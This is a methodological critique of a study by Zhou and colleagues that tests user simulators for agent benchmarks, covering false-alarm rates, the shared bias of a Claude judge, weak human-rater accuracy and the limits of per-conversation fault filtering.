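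The rule for detection also favours a suite with more measures, since a change counts as detected if any one measure detects it. The new suite has eight basic measures, while the tested version of VISTA has three because it leaves out the counts of tool use and agent failures. If each measure had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a suite of eight would give a false alarm for 18% of harmless changes and a suite of three for 7%. Most of the detections are too clear to be explained by false alarms, but the difference in suite size makes the totals of ten and five less comparable than they look.

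Language models do nearly all the judging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the simulated users' reactions. It also labelled the real users' reactions, from about 1,000 sessions per agent, that the researchers used to derive the reference ranking. If Claude misreads a resigned "ok" as approval, the error enters both rankings and can make them agree because they share the same mistake. The simulator with the highest overall score also runs on a Claude model, which may write in ways that are easy for the judge to classify. Zhou and colleagues say that the reference ranking could come from human comparisons instead, so the two rankings would no longer share a judge.

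Human raters were little help in checking the faults. When asked to pick the faulty replay from a pair that included a control, they were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They did no better than guessing on front-loading. Even when the simulated user had switched language, an obvious fault, they reached only 68%, which suggests that the comparison was difficult or confusing.

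Detecting a fault from average scores is also much easier than identifying which conversations contain it. The researchers pooled five faults that affect individual conversations and set a threshold that let through only 5% of the faulty replays. At that threshold, their best measure kept 10% of the unmodified control replays, so a benchmark designer who used it to discard faulty conversations would also discard most of the unmodified ones.
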